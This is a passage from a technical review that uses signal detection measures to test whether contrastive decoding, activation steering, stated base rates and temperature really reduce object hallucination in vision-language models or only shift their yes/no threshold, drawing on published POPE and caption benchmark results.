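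A larger average shift for present objects does not show that the model separates them better from absent ones. Suppose the degraded image is so poor that the model gives the same margin, a, to every question. Then Δ = m − a, which is larger for present objects because their original margins were larger. The new margin is (1 + α)m − αa, which leaves the questions in the same order. If a is −2 and α is 1, the model answers "Yes" whenever m is above −1 instead of 0, so its threshold has dropped without it gaining any information.

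At β = 0.1, the cut-off removes the weaker answer whenever the margin is more than ln 10, or about 2.3, away from 0. Contrastive decoding can therefore change an answer only when its margin is within this range, however large α is.

### Higher accuracy from more "Yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested these methods on POPE, the benchmark of balanced yes/no questions about objects. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most likely answer. The table shows their results for VCD on two sets of questions, one with photographs from the COCO dataset and one from GQA. The last four columns are calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates using the formulas in the previous section.

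| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 0.85 | 0.23 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

VCD made the model's criterion more liberal on both sets of questions and did not improve sensitivity. The shift raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had been answering "No" too often, by bringing it closer to balance. It lowered accuracy on the GQA questions because the criterion there was already slightly liberal.

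Contrastive decoding pushes answers towards "Yes" because it subtracts the output of a degraded pass that leans towards "No". The model answered "Yes" to only 28% of the COCO questions with the noisy image, compared with 39% with the clean image. According to Yin and colleagues, noise hides parts of the picture, so the model fails to find the object and answers "No". The degraded pass therefore produced mostly omissions instead of the fabrications the method's inventors expected.

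Two sham methods that could not improve perception were used to confirm that a push towards "Yes" was enough to explain the gains. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On the random COCO questions, the prompt method reached 87.6% and the answer-changing method 89.6%, against 88.6% for VCD.

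Many published gains also depend on the baseline. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with sampling, in which the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities. In one example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a phone that was not in the image and gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%, so sampling would fabricate a phone 8.8% of the time. The cut-off removes "Yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the answer is always "No", as with greedy decoding. Removing this randomness improves measured sensitivity, but greedy decoding does so without a second pass.

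The cut-off accounts for only part of VCD's gain over sampling on the random COCO questions, where sampling was 83.6% accurate, the cut-off alone 85.4% and VCD 87.8%. On the adversarial questions, VCD was less accurate than the cut-off alone, at 81.1% compared with 81.8%. These differences between VCD and the cut-off alone are consistent with the shift towards "Yes", which helps on the random questions and hurts on the adversarial ones.

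The original VCD results for LLaVA-1.5 show the same trade-off. On the adversarial COCO questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, and Leng and colleagues attributed this model's gains mainly to recall. The published precision and recall imply that H rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and F from 0.15 to 0.22. For InstructBLIP, F instead fell from 0.27 to 0.20 while H stayed at 0.79, but the baseline again used sampling, so the second pass may not have caused the improvement.

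### Testing the shift question by question

A shift in the overall yes-rate could hide useful corrections to individual answers. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. They recorded the model's margin in both passes, using α = 1 and greedy decoding. The model had answered "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and fabricated an object about 260 times.

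A useful correction would push fabricated "Yes" answers towards "No" more strongly than correct ones. The researchers measured this with a selectivity AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fabrication gets pushed harder towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct "Yes". A correction that pushed both kinds of answer equally would score 0.5.

| Method | Selectivity AUC | Mean shift, fabricated "Yes" | Mean shift, correct "Yes" | Fabrications pushed further towards "Yes" |
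|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's confidence interval includes 0.5. ICD pushes in the right direction, but the difference of 0.11 between the two groups is tiny compared with the "Yes" answers' median margin of 3.16. SID scores highest, but it moves most fabrications further towards "Yes". It is selective only in that it pushes correct answers harder.

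Bendre and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a real correction. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the object was present. They then used its predictions to build an oracle shift that suppressed "Yes" for absent objects, which reached an AUC of nearly 0.89. When they mixed progressively weaker selective shifts into each method's own shift, the test still detected selective shifts 9 to 24 times smaller than the method's average shift.

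The model therefore had the information needed for a correction, but most of that information was also present in the degraded passes. The same kind of classifier could still detect the object from the degraded pass, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD. The subtraction tends to cancel evidence that appears in both passes.

However, SID and ICD have AUCs clearly above chance, so the claim that their shifts are unrelated to fabrication is too strong. A shift can produce such an AUC without adding new information if it simply grows with the original margin, as in the case of the constant degraded margin above. The published averages suggest that VCD partly amplifies whichever answer the model already preferred. Its shift is above +3 for "Yes" answers but averages only +1.23 over all questions, which implies about −0.4 for "No" answers.

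In a second control, Bendre and colleagues tested whether the variation in shifts between questions is useful. They discarded the degraded pass and added one constant to every margin. The best constant, about +0.84, reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method. Replacing each method's shifts with their average also raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, but lowered it by 0.11 points for ICD. A constant contains no information about any image, so the variation between questions barely helped ICD and hurt VCD and SID.

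The next table shows which errors changed, with rates computed from the published accuracies and yes-rates.

| Decoding | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.49% | 41.2% | 0.77 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| VCD | 85.04% | 48.2% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| ICD | 85.04% | 40.0% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| SID | 85.89% | 44.3% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.23 | 0.26 |

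For greedy decoding, for example, H = 0.8549 + 0.412 − 0.5 ≈ 0.77 and F = 0.412 − 0.8549 + 0.5 ≈ 0.06. VCD is meant to reduce fabrication, but it more than doubled false assertions, from 257 to about 590 among 4,500 absent objects, while reducing omissions from about 1,050 to about 750. ICD slightly reduced false assertions and slightly increased omissions.

VCD's lower d′ might partly reflect its more liberal threshold, because the variances may be unequal. A rough check is to fit a straight line in z units to the greedy result and the accuracy of the best constant, which gives a slope of about 0.84. On the fitted curve, the original model would reach an H of about 0.87 at VCD's false-alarm rate, whereas VCD reaches 0.83. SID falls about one point below the curve and ICD lies on it. Moving the original model's threshold would therefore have done as well as any of the three methods, and better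 than VCD.

The best constant does not reduce fabrication either. It is positive, so it can only add "Yes" answers, and on the same fitted curve it would raise F to about 0.11 or 0.12. It raises accuracy because greedy LLaVA-1.5 omits far more than it fabricates. The wrong "Yes" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE also make any move towards "Yes" look more accurate than it is.

### Controls for captions

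Captions have no single yes/no margin, so Bendre and colleagues compared whole decoding methods on 500 COCO images. One control applied the cut-off when sampling words but left out the contrast. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one fabricated object, with β = 0.1 for every method that uses the cut-off.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
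| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the fewest fabrications on all three models. On the two newer ones, the cut-off without the contrast also produced fewer fabrications than either contrastive method, by several points. Yin and colleagues had also found that adding the contrastive methods to greedy decoding raised the share of captions with a fabrication, from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

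In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment on LLaVA-1.5 with random Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. The fabrication rate was 51.4% with noise and 57.2% with VCD. In the comparison with SID, it was 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with SID, which is a tie because one run of 500 captions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If random noise does at least as well, the reduction in fabrication does not depend on the specific values from the second pass.

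They also report that the adjustment raised the scores of fabricated object words more often than it lowered them. This is weaker evidence because it covers only words the model wrote, and a word is more likely to appear if the adjustment has raised its score. Looking at the ten most likely candidates at each step avoids most of this problem. Among those candidates, SID on LLaVA-1.5 behaved as intended, raising the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowering the scores of 61% of the fabricated ones. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, though, the scores of most real and most fabricated objects moved in the same direction.

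### Variants that may add information

In *BTS* (2026), short for "Blind Trust Syndrome", the tendency to answer as if there were no image, Shin compared two ways of degrading the image on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. On 2,400 adversarial POPE questions, contrastive decoding with a noisy image raised false positives from 141 to 220 and lowered omissions only from 253 to 243. The setup is close to VCD but not an exact replication, since it used less noise than the original POPE tests.

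When the contrast used no image instead of a noisy one, false positives fell to 125 and omissions to 247. Because both errors fell, this is a gain in sensitivity, but a small one of 22 errors in 2,400 questions. It fits the reasoning about e and p, because removing the image comes closer than adding noise to isolating the model's expectations. The gain did not carry over to every model. On 1,000 adversarial questions with LLaVA-NeXT, the same method removed 14 omissions and added 13 fabrications.

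*Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID) reported much larger gains over greedy decoding, with LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split rising from 79.1% to 83.2%. On a balanced set, the hit rate H can be calculated from accuracy A and the F1 score as H = F1(1 − A)/(1 − F1). The published figures imply that SID's hit rate was about 0.91 on the random and popular splits but only 0.77 on the adversarial split, although all three use the same questions about present objects. Later tests have not reproduced a gain of this size.

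Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept that changes in the yes-rate distort POPE results but argue that some contrastive methods still help. In their yes/no test, VCD and SID raised both H and F. AvisC, which like SID alters the model's internal representation of the image, raised H from 0.744 to 0.760 and lowered F from 0.081 to 0.070, so d′ rose from about 2.05 to 2.18 and c barely changed. However, the greedy run by Bendre and colleagues did slightly better on both rates without contrast (H = 0.767, F = 0.057). The two studies may have used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

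Chen and colleagues' main test avoids the yes/no threshold by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B to choose which one of five objects is present in each of 2,000 images. Accuracy was 71.1% without contrastive decoding, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. Raising α from 1 to 3 improved accuracy further with ICD and AvisC but reduced it to 77.2% with SID and 63.3% with VCD.

These gains cannot come from a preference for "Yes", and they are the best evidence that some degraded passes supply useful information. But they may overstate how much, because the accuracies come from sampled answers, and contrast can widen the gaps between scores so that sampling behaves more like greedy decoding. Without a greedy baseline, it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after accounting for this effect. The benefit also varies by model. ICD lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy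 from 47.2% to 41.7%.

A more direct way to get a selective shift is to train a detector. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* replaces the degraded pass with a small classifier, trained on labelled examples of past errors, that uses the model's internal signals to estimate whether a word is a fabrication. For LLaVA-1.5 captions on AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were fabricated fell from 10.0% with the baseline, again a form of sampling, to 7.0%, while coverage fell only from 52.0% to 51.2%.

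The case against contrastive decoding is strongest for VCD on yes/no questions. Bendre and colleagues' question-by-question analysis covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, because it required storing the activations of every layer for both passes. Their caption results cover three models but count only COCO's 80 kinds of object and don't include object recall, so the effect on omissions in captions is still unknown. The constant test is much easier to repeat on larger models, since it needs only the yes/no margins and correct labels.

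## What steering vectors, prompts and temperature change

Contrastive decoding changes scores that the model has already computed, whereas activation steering changes the internal activations from which the model computes them. An operator can also reword the prompt or change the temperature, neither of which needs preparation. In the tests that measured sensitivity and criterion separately, steering vectors and prompts mostly moved the criterion and sometimes reduced sensitivity. A higher temperature mainly makes yes/no answers noisier. Some of the best measurements come from text-only models, so they may not predict how large the effects are on answers about images.

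### How to make and apply a steering vector

A model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, every token (a word, part of a word or a patch of the image) has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers read. Activation steering pushes these numbers in a chosen direction:

1. Gather pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same request with and without the image, or a faithful caption and a version with invented objects.
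2. Run the model on both inputs in each pair and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract one activation from the other and average the differences over all pairs. The result is the vector v.
4. While the model answers a new request, replace each activation h at that layer with h + λv.

The strength λ sets how far the vector v shifts the model's activations, and a negative λ shifts them in the opposite direction. If v is the average activation with an image minus the average without one, a positive λ makes the activations more like those the model has when it is given an image.

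Many methods follow this recipe but differ in how they find the direction, what operation they apply, and at which layers and tokens they apply it. A reader needs these details to compare them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works, 48 of which concern changes to internal states. A direction that separates two sets of inputs may still have no influence on the answer, because later layers may not use it. To test this, researchers add the vector and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

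### The effect on the yes/no margin

Let m be the yes/no margin before steering. For a small λ, the new margin is approximately

m + λ(g · v)

Here g is the gradient of the margin m, which gives the rate at which m changes with each number in the activation. The product g · v weights each rate by the matching entry of the vector v and adds up the results.

If g · v is the same for every question, the vector adds a constant to every margin and moves only the criterion, as in the previous section. This happens if the operator adds the vector just before the model computes its word scores. Each score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so the margin is u · h, where u is the weights for "Yes" minus the weights for "No". The vector therefore shifts every margin by exactly λ(u · v), which is 0.8 if, for example, u · v = 0.4 and λ = 2.

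If the operator adds the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers' response to it depends on the question, so g varies. Variation unrelated to whether the object is present acts as noise. If the margins have a standard deviation of σ within each group and the shifts have a standard deviation of s, this noise multiplies d′ by 1/√(1 + s²/σ²). When s is three quarters of σ, d′ falls by 20%. As with contrastive decoding, sensitivity can rise only if the shift favours present objects over absent ones with the same original margin.

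A fixed vector is the same for every image, so it contains no information about whether a particular kitchen counter has a cup on it. Adding it can improve sensitivity only by helping later layers make better use of evidence already in the activations.

### Two methods tested on POPE

Liu, Ye and Zou (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI), which steers both the vision encoder and the language decoder. They had noticed that about 15% of the vision encoder's features changed a lot when they added noise to an image, and that averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced fabrication. To get the same benefit without the extra computation, they masked random parts of each example image 50 times, averaged the activations of the masked copies and subtracted the activations of the original.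 The visual vector is the main direction of these differences across a few dozen images. For the textual vector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite accurate captions to include invented objects, and took the main direction of the difference between the language decoder's activations for the two versions.

They tested VTI on POPE. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model and split | Steering | H | F | d′ | c |
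|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | None | 0.77 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5, random | VTI | 0.84 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | None | 0.77 | 0.25 | 1.4 | −0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | VTI | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-VL, random | None | 0.72 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-VL, random | VTI | 0.79 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | None | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
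| Qwen-VL, popular | VTI | 0.78 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 0.36 |

LLaVA-1.5 fabricated and omitted less, which is a gain in sensitivity. Qwen-VL answered "Yes" more readily with no gain in sensitivity, so it omitted less but fabricated about twice as often. Its accuracy still rose because it had been answering "No" too often.

The gain for LLaVA-1.5 may partly reflect a weak baseline. Unsteered accuracy on the random split was 83.5%, close to the 83.6% that Yin and colleagues measured when the model sampled its answers, and well below the 87.1% they measured with greedy decoding. The steered hit rate also fell from 0.84 on the random split to 0.80 on the adversarial one, although both splits use the same questions about present objects. This suggests that the answers were partly random or that the steering strength differed between splits.

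A later comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, found no gain from VTI. LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy was 84.8% with VTI and 85.1% without it.

Token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS) builds its vector from the difference between the most and least image-dependent words in an answer. The image affects only a few words in a typical answer. Most words had nearly the same log-probability with and without the image, so averaging over all words dilutes the useful signal. TLVS then refines the vector on answers that people have corrected, while the model's weights stay fixed.

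TLVS also varies the steering strength, λ, from word to word. At each step, the model predicts the next word with and without the image, and λ grows with the difference between the two predictions. This takes two passes per word and about doubles the running time. On captions, a fixed strength reduced coverage along with fabrication, and varying the strength recovered the coverage.

With varying strength, each yes/no question has its own λ, so the shift can differ between questions. But the difference between the two predictions measures how much the image matters, whichever answer it supports, so a large λ doesn't by itself separate present objects from absent ones.

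| Version of TLVS | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| Initial vector, fixed strength | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Refined vector, fixed strength | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Refined vector, varying strength | 89.8% | 87.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report POPE accuracy without yes-rates, so a reader can't recover H and F. As a rough comparison, the best constant Bendre and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5 raised accuracy by 1.4 points from a similar baseline. The initial vector gained 1.7 points, which is about what a moved threshold could achieve. The full method gained 4.7 points, which is too much for a moved threshold alone, so it probably also improved sensitivity. The largest increase came from the refinement on corrected answers, which gives the method labelled evidence that ordinary steering lacks. On the newer Qwen model, the full method gained only 0.4 points.

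### A "fear" direction and unsafe buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) measured both sensitivity and criterion in a steered vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model inspected photographs of buildings after an earthquake and had to label each building Green (safe to use), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). It first wrote a structured report on the damage, then read this report together with similar past cases and safety rules, and chose a label. The test had 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe and 28 were safer (Green or Yellow). A Red label for a safer building counted as a false alarm.

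The unsteered model labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings Red. Fear tends to make people more cautious about risk, so Zhou looked for a direction for fear in the model. The steering vector was the average activation for photographs of frightening scenes minus the average for neutral scenes, at three of the later layers. Zhou removed photographs of damaged buildings, disasters and similar subjects so that the vector would not simply encode rubble.

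The steering strength was half the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes. It could not be much higher because, at the full difference, balanced accuracy on a separate emotion-recognition task fell from 61% to 34%. Guessing would give 25%.

The next table shows the main results. The counts are calculated from the published recall figures and numbers of Red labels, except in the "threshold" row, which uses the published d′ and c.

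| Condition | Unsafe buildings found (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold for Red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| No steering, correct damage report supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

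Adding the fear direction raised recall of unsafe buildings from 27.0% to 75.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 31 to 67 percentage points. The false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 36%. The criterion fell by 1.515 and d′ by 0.493, so the model became much more likely to answer "unsafe" but showed no improvement in distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones. Detection theory calls this shift "liberal" because "unsafe" is the positive answer, although in everyday terms the model became more cautious. Neither a random direction of the same length (p = 0.46) nor a happiness direction (p = 0.84) had a significant effect on recall.

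The change in d′ is far less certain than the change in c. The unsteered model made no false alarms, so its d′ depends heavily on the loglinear correction, which replaces 0 out of 28 with 0.5 out of 29, or 1.7%. With ten times as many buildings and the same observed rates, d′ before steering would be about 2.3. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would make no false alarms among 28 buildings about a quarter of the time, and its d′ would be about 1.0. So sensitivity before steering could have been well above the 1.03 measured afterwards, or about the same.

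The control conditions show how much a single building can change d′. When Zhou amplified a small set of fear-related neurons instead of adding the vector, the model found one more unsafe building and made one false alarm, and d′ fell by 0.41. The random direction produced only two false alarms but lowered d′ by 0.60, more than the fear direction did. With the fear direction subtracted, the model never answered Red. The resulting d′ of −0.11 comes entirely from the correction and the unequal group sizes, so it doesn't measure perception.

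The shift in the criterion, c, is more certain. Even if the true false-alarm rate before steering was 5%, c would have started at about 1.1 and fallen by about 1.3.

Lowering the threshold on the unsteered model's own probability of Red is an easier way to get more Red labels. Zhou lowered it until the model gave 38 Red labels, as many as with steering, and found a d′ of 0.53, compared with 1.03 with steering. Zhou takes this as a practical reason to prefer steering. The steered model found three more unsafe buildings and raised three fewer false alarms, but the standard error of each d′ is about 0.3, so the result is promising but needs a larger test.

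Steering the model only while it wrote the damage report produced 94% of the gain in recall. Steering only the final choice of label, with the report held fixed, produced 6%. The vector therefore did more than add a constant to the margin between labels. It changed the descriptions, making the reported damage more severe in 21 reports and less severe in 15. In 38 of the 65 reports, even the stated type of construction differed from the unsteered version. Someone who reads the report as well as the label would need to check it for new fabrications.

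The last row of the table suggests that perception was a large part of the unsteered model's problem, although Zhou concludes that only its criterion was at fault. Given a correct damage report, the unsteered model more than doubled its recall, finding 23 unsafe buildings without the ten false alarms that steering caused, or any others. It still missed 14, so its criterion may also have been too strict.

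### Text-only models deciding whether to act

Dong and colleagues steered five text-only models on a test with 600 examples, half of which required a call to an external tool. To find the steering vector, they used a separate set of questions about whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation. They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's "Yes" or "No" from its activations, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. For each model, they chose the steering strength that made it most ready to act while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

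| Text-only model | c before | c after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-24B | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

On a balanced test with a fixed d′ and equal variances, accuracy is highest when c is 0 and falls equally as c moves in either direction. Moving towards action can therefore help only a model that is too conservative. Qwen3-8B and phi-4 were already too ready to act, and both lost accuracy.

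Mistral-24B looks like an exception, because its criterion ended closer to neutral and its accuracy still fell. The published figures imply that its d′ fell by about a fifth, from 1.1 to 0.9, which the selection rule allowed. With its original d′, the same change in criterion would have raised accuracy by about one point. Even the best possible criterion would have raised it by only about 1.4 points, because accuracy changes slowly near c = 0, so a small loss of sensitivity can cancel the gain. The drop in phi-4's accuracy must also come mostly from lower sensitivity, because its criterion hardly moved.

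A second experiment shows the role of the starting point more clearly. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves and tested them on six other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards action in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points wherever a model had started out conservative. Where a model had started out liberal, balanced accuracy mostly fell by up to four points or stayed within the margin of error, though in one case it fell by about ten points.

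An operator should therefore measure the starting criterion before choosing a direction. When Dong and colleagues steered all five original models towards action on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. It fell in only one when they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, they tried adding a constant to that word's score instead, again chosen using 50 examples. This did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations, as one would expect if the steering vector mainly has the effect of adding a constant.

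The evidence that the direction itself matters is mixed. In a larger group of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards action, but only four of them passed both of the study's controls. One control compared the vector with random vectors, and the other removed any overlap with known directions such as refusal and sycophancy.

A shift in criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues tested this by reversing the question, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant the model should act. Most of the shift in the trained models reversed too, so they had mainly become more likely to say "Yes". A steering vector could likewise favour "No", which would reduce fabrications when the question about an image is "Is there a cup?" but could increase them when it is "Is the counter free of cups?". A tester can detect this by asking both versions.

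### Temperature

With greedy decoding, temperature has no effect on a yes/no answer. The model divides the margin by the temperature T, which does not change its sign. Temperature matters only when the model samples its answer. It then says "Yes" with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the margin and answering "Yes" if the total is above 0. If the margins in each group are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the noise multiplies both d′ and c by about σ/√(σ² + 3.3T²).

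As an example, take the model from the first section with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, and suppose that σ is 3.

| Decoding | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.35 | 0.14 |

Raising the temperature increases both omissions and fabrications, so it moves the model to a worse ROC curve rather than along the same one. For short answers about what an image contains, greedy decoding or a very low temperature is the sensible default.

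Cacioli found what looks like the opposite in three text-only models that answered factual questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. As the temperature rose, the area under the ROC curve increased by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and dataset, and the criterion became less liberal. On one set of trivia questions, the criterion moved from about −2.5 to −1.4 in Llama-3-8B-Base, the model that changed most.

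The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The larger area in Cacioli's study means that the log-probabilities better separated correct answers from incorrect ones at high temperatures. But on the same trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as the temperature rose. A higher temperature may therefore cause more errors while making confidence scores more useful for finding them.

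### Stated base rates and cautious instructions

A prompt can move the criterion by telling the model how common the positive answer is. An ideal observer who learns that a share π of the items is positive adds ln[π/(1 − π)] to the log-odds of every item. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should therefore raise every margin by ln 16, or about 2.77. The shift is the same for every item, so it should leave sensitivity unchanged.

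In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with text-only models from six families. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI-generated texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Base models, which have had only their initial training, shifted by less than 2.77, the change in log-odds from 20% to 80%. Most models trained further as assistants shifted by more than that, so they overreacted to the stated share.

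Some criteria did not move, perhaps partly because many models gave almost every text the same answer. A shift in the margin then changes few answers, so c can change only slightly.

The order of the options can matter as much as the base rate. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the short chat messages AI-generated when the words "human" and "AI" appeared in one order, and 0% when they were reversed. Laubrock averaged the margins over both orders to remove this effect. An operator comparing prompts for a vision-language model should do the same if the question lists its possible answers.

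General instructions to be cautious have less predictable effects than a stated rate. Cacioli gave the text-only models system prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answers, and neither produced a graded shift. The conservative prompt made the two assistant models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. It changed the criterion by no more than 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the instruction "Answer Yes if possible", which names the answer to prefer, and this did change how the model answered questions about images.

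For an operator who wants fewer fabrications, stating a base rate in the prompt has the advantage that the intended shift can be calculated. Telling a vision-language model that 20% of the objects in the questions are present, instead of 50%, should lower its margins by ln 4, or about 1.4. The text-only results suggest that an assistant model may lower them by more than this. The operator can check without labels by running the same questions with both prompts and comparing the average margins.

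## Whether captions become more accurate or only say less

Steering can make captions more accurate without giving the model better evidence about the image, if the model names fewer objects and drops the doubtful ones first. In most published tests, methods that reduced fabrication also reduced the number of real objects mentioned. With a few methods, captions from 2023 and 2024 models mentioned nearly as many real objects as before, but one of these methods reduced the number by about an eighth on the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

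### Six methods on three models

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, use "risk suppression" to mean a fall in fabrication that comes from making fewer claims about the image. To detect it, they paired each fabrication score with a measure of recall from the same captions: CHAIR with object recall on 500 COCO photographs, and Hal (the share of captions with a fabrication) with Cover on AMBER.

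They ran the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP without steering and with six steering methods. VCD and M3ID are forms of contrastive decoding. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention, the weights that set how much each image patch and earlier word contributes to the next word. CEI and AFTER change other internal activations. The table shows the results for LLaVA-NeXT, in percent except for length.

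| Method | COCO captions with a fabrication | Object recall | Length (tokens) | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 173 | 50.3 | 61.1 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 171 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 190 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 152 | 48.2 | 60.5 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 140 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 173 | 50.3 | 59.9 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 216 | 35.6 | 58.7 |

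Fabrication and recall tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of r = 0.73 on COCO and r = 0.70 on AMBER. But each correlation rests on only seven points, one per row, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.96 for COCO and about −0.11 to 0.95 for AMBER. Each correlation also depends heavily on one method. Removing VCD lowers the COCO correlation to 0.47, and removing AFTER lowers the AMBER correlation to the same value.

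The results for all three models are more convincing. The same calculation gives 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP on COCO, and 0.77 and 0.20 on AMBER. Steering lowered the share of captions with a fabrication in 19 of the 36 combinations of model, method and benchmark. Recall or Cover fell in 17 of those 19, by less than one point in four of them. In one of the two exceptions, recall rose by only 0.1 points. In the other, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised its Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%, but AFTER had been set up using AMBER data.

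With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT's captions were a quarter longer but named fewer of the objects in the photographs, so measuring length alone would have missed the drop in recall.

Fazli and colleagues note that CAAC and CEI, both from their own group, preserved recall on LLaVA-NeXT. But the reductions in fabrication were about three points or less, and the standard error for 500 captions is about two points. With CEI, the share of mentioned objects that were fabricated rose from 9.1% to 9.8%. Both methods had much larger effects on LLaVA-1.5. CAAC lowered the share of captions with a fabrication from 46.6% to 38.2%, while recall fell by 5.2 points. CEI lowered it to 31.0%, while recall fell by 11.0 points.

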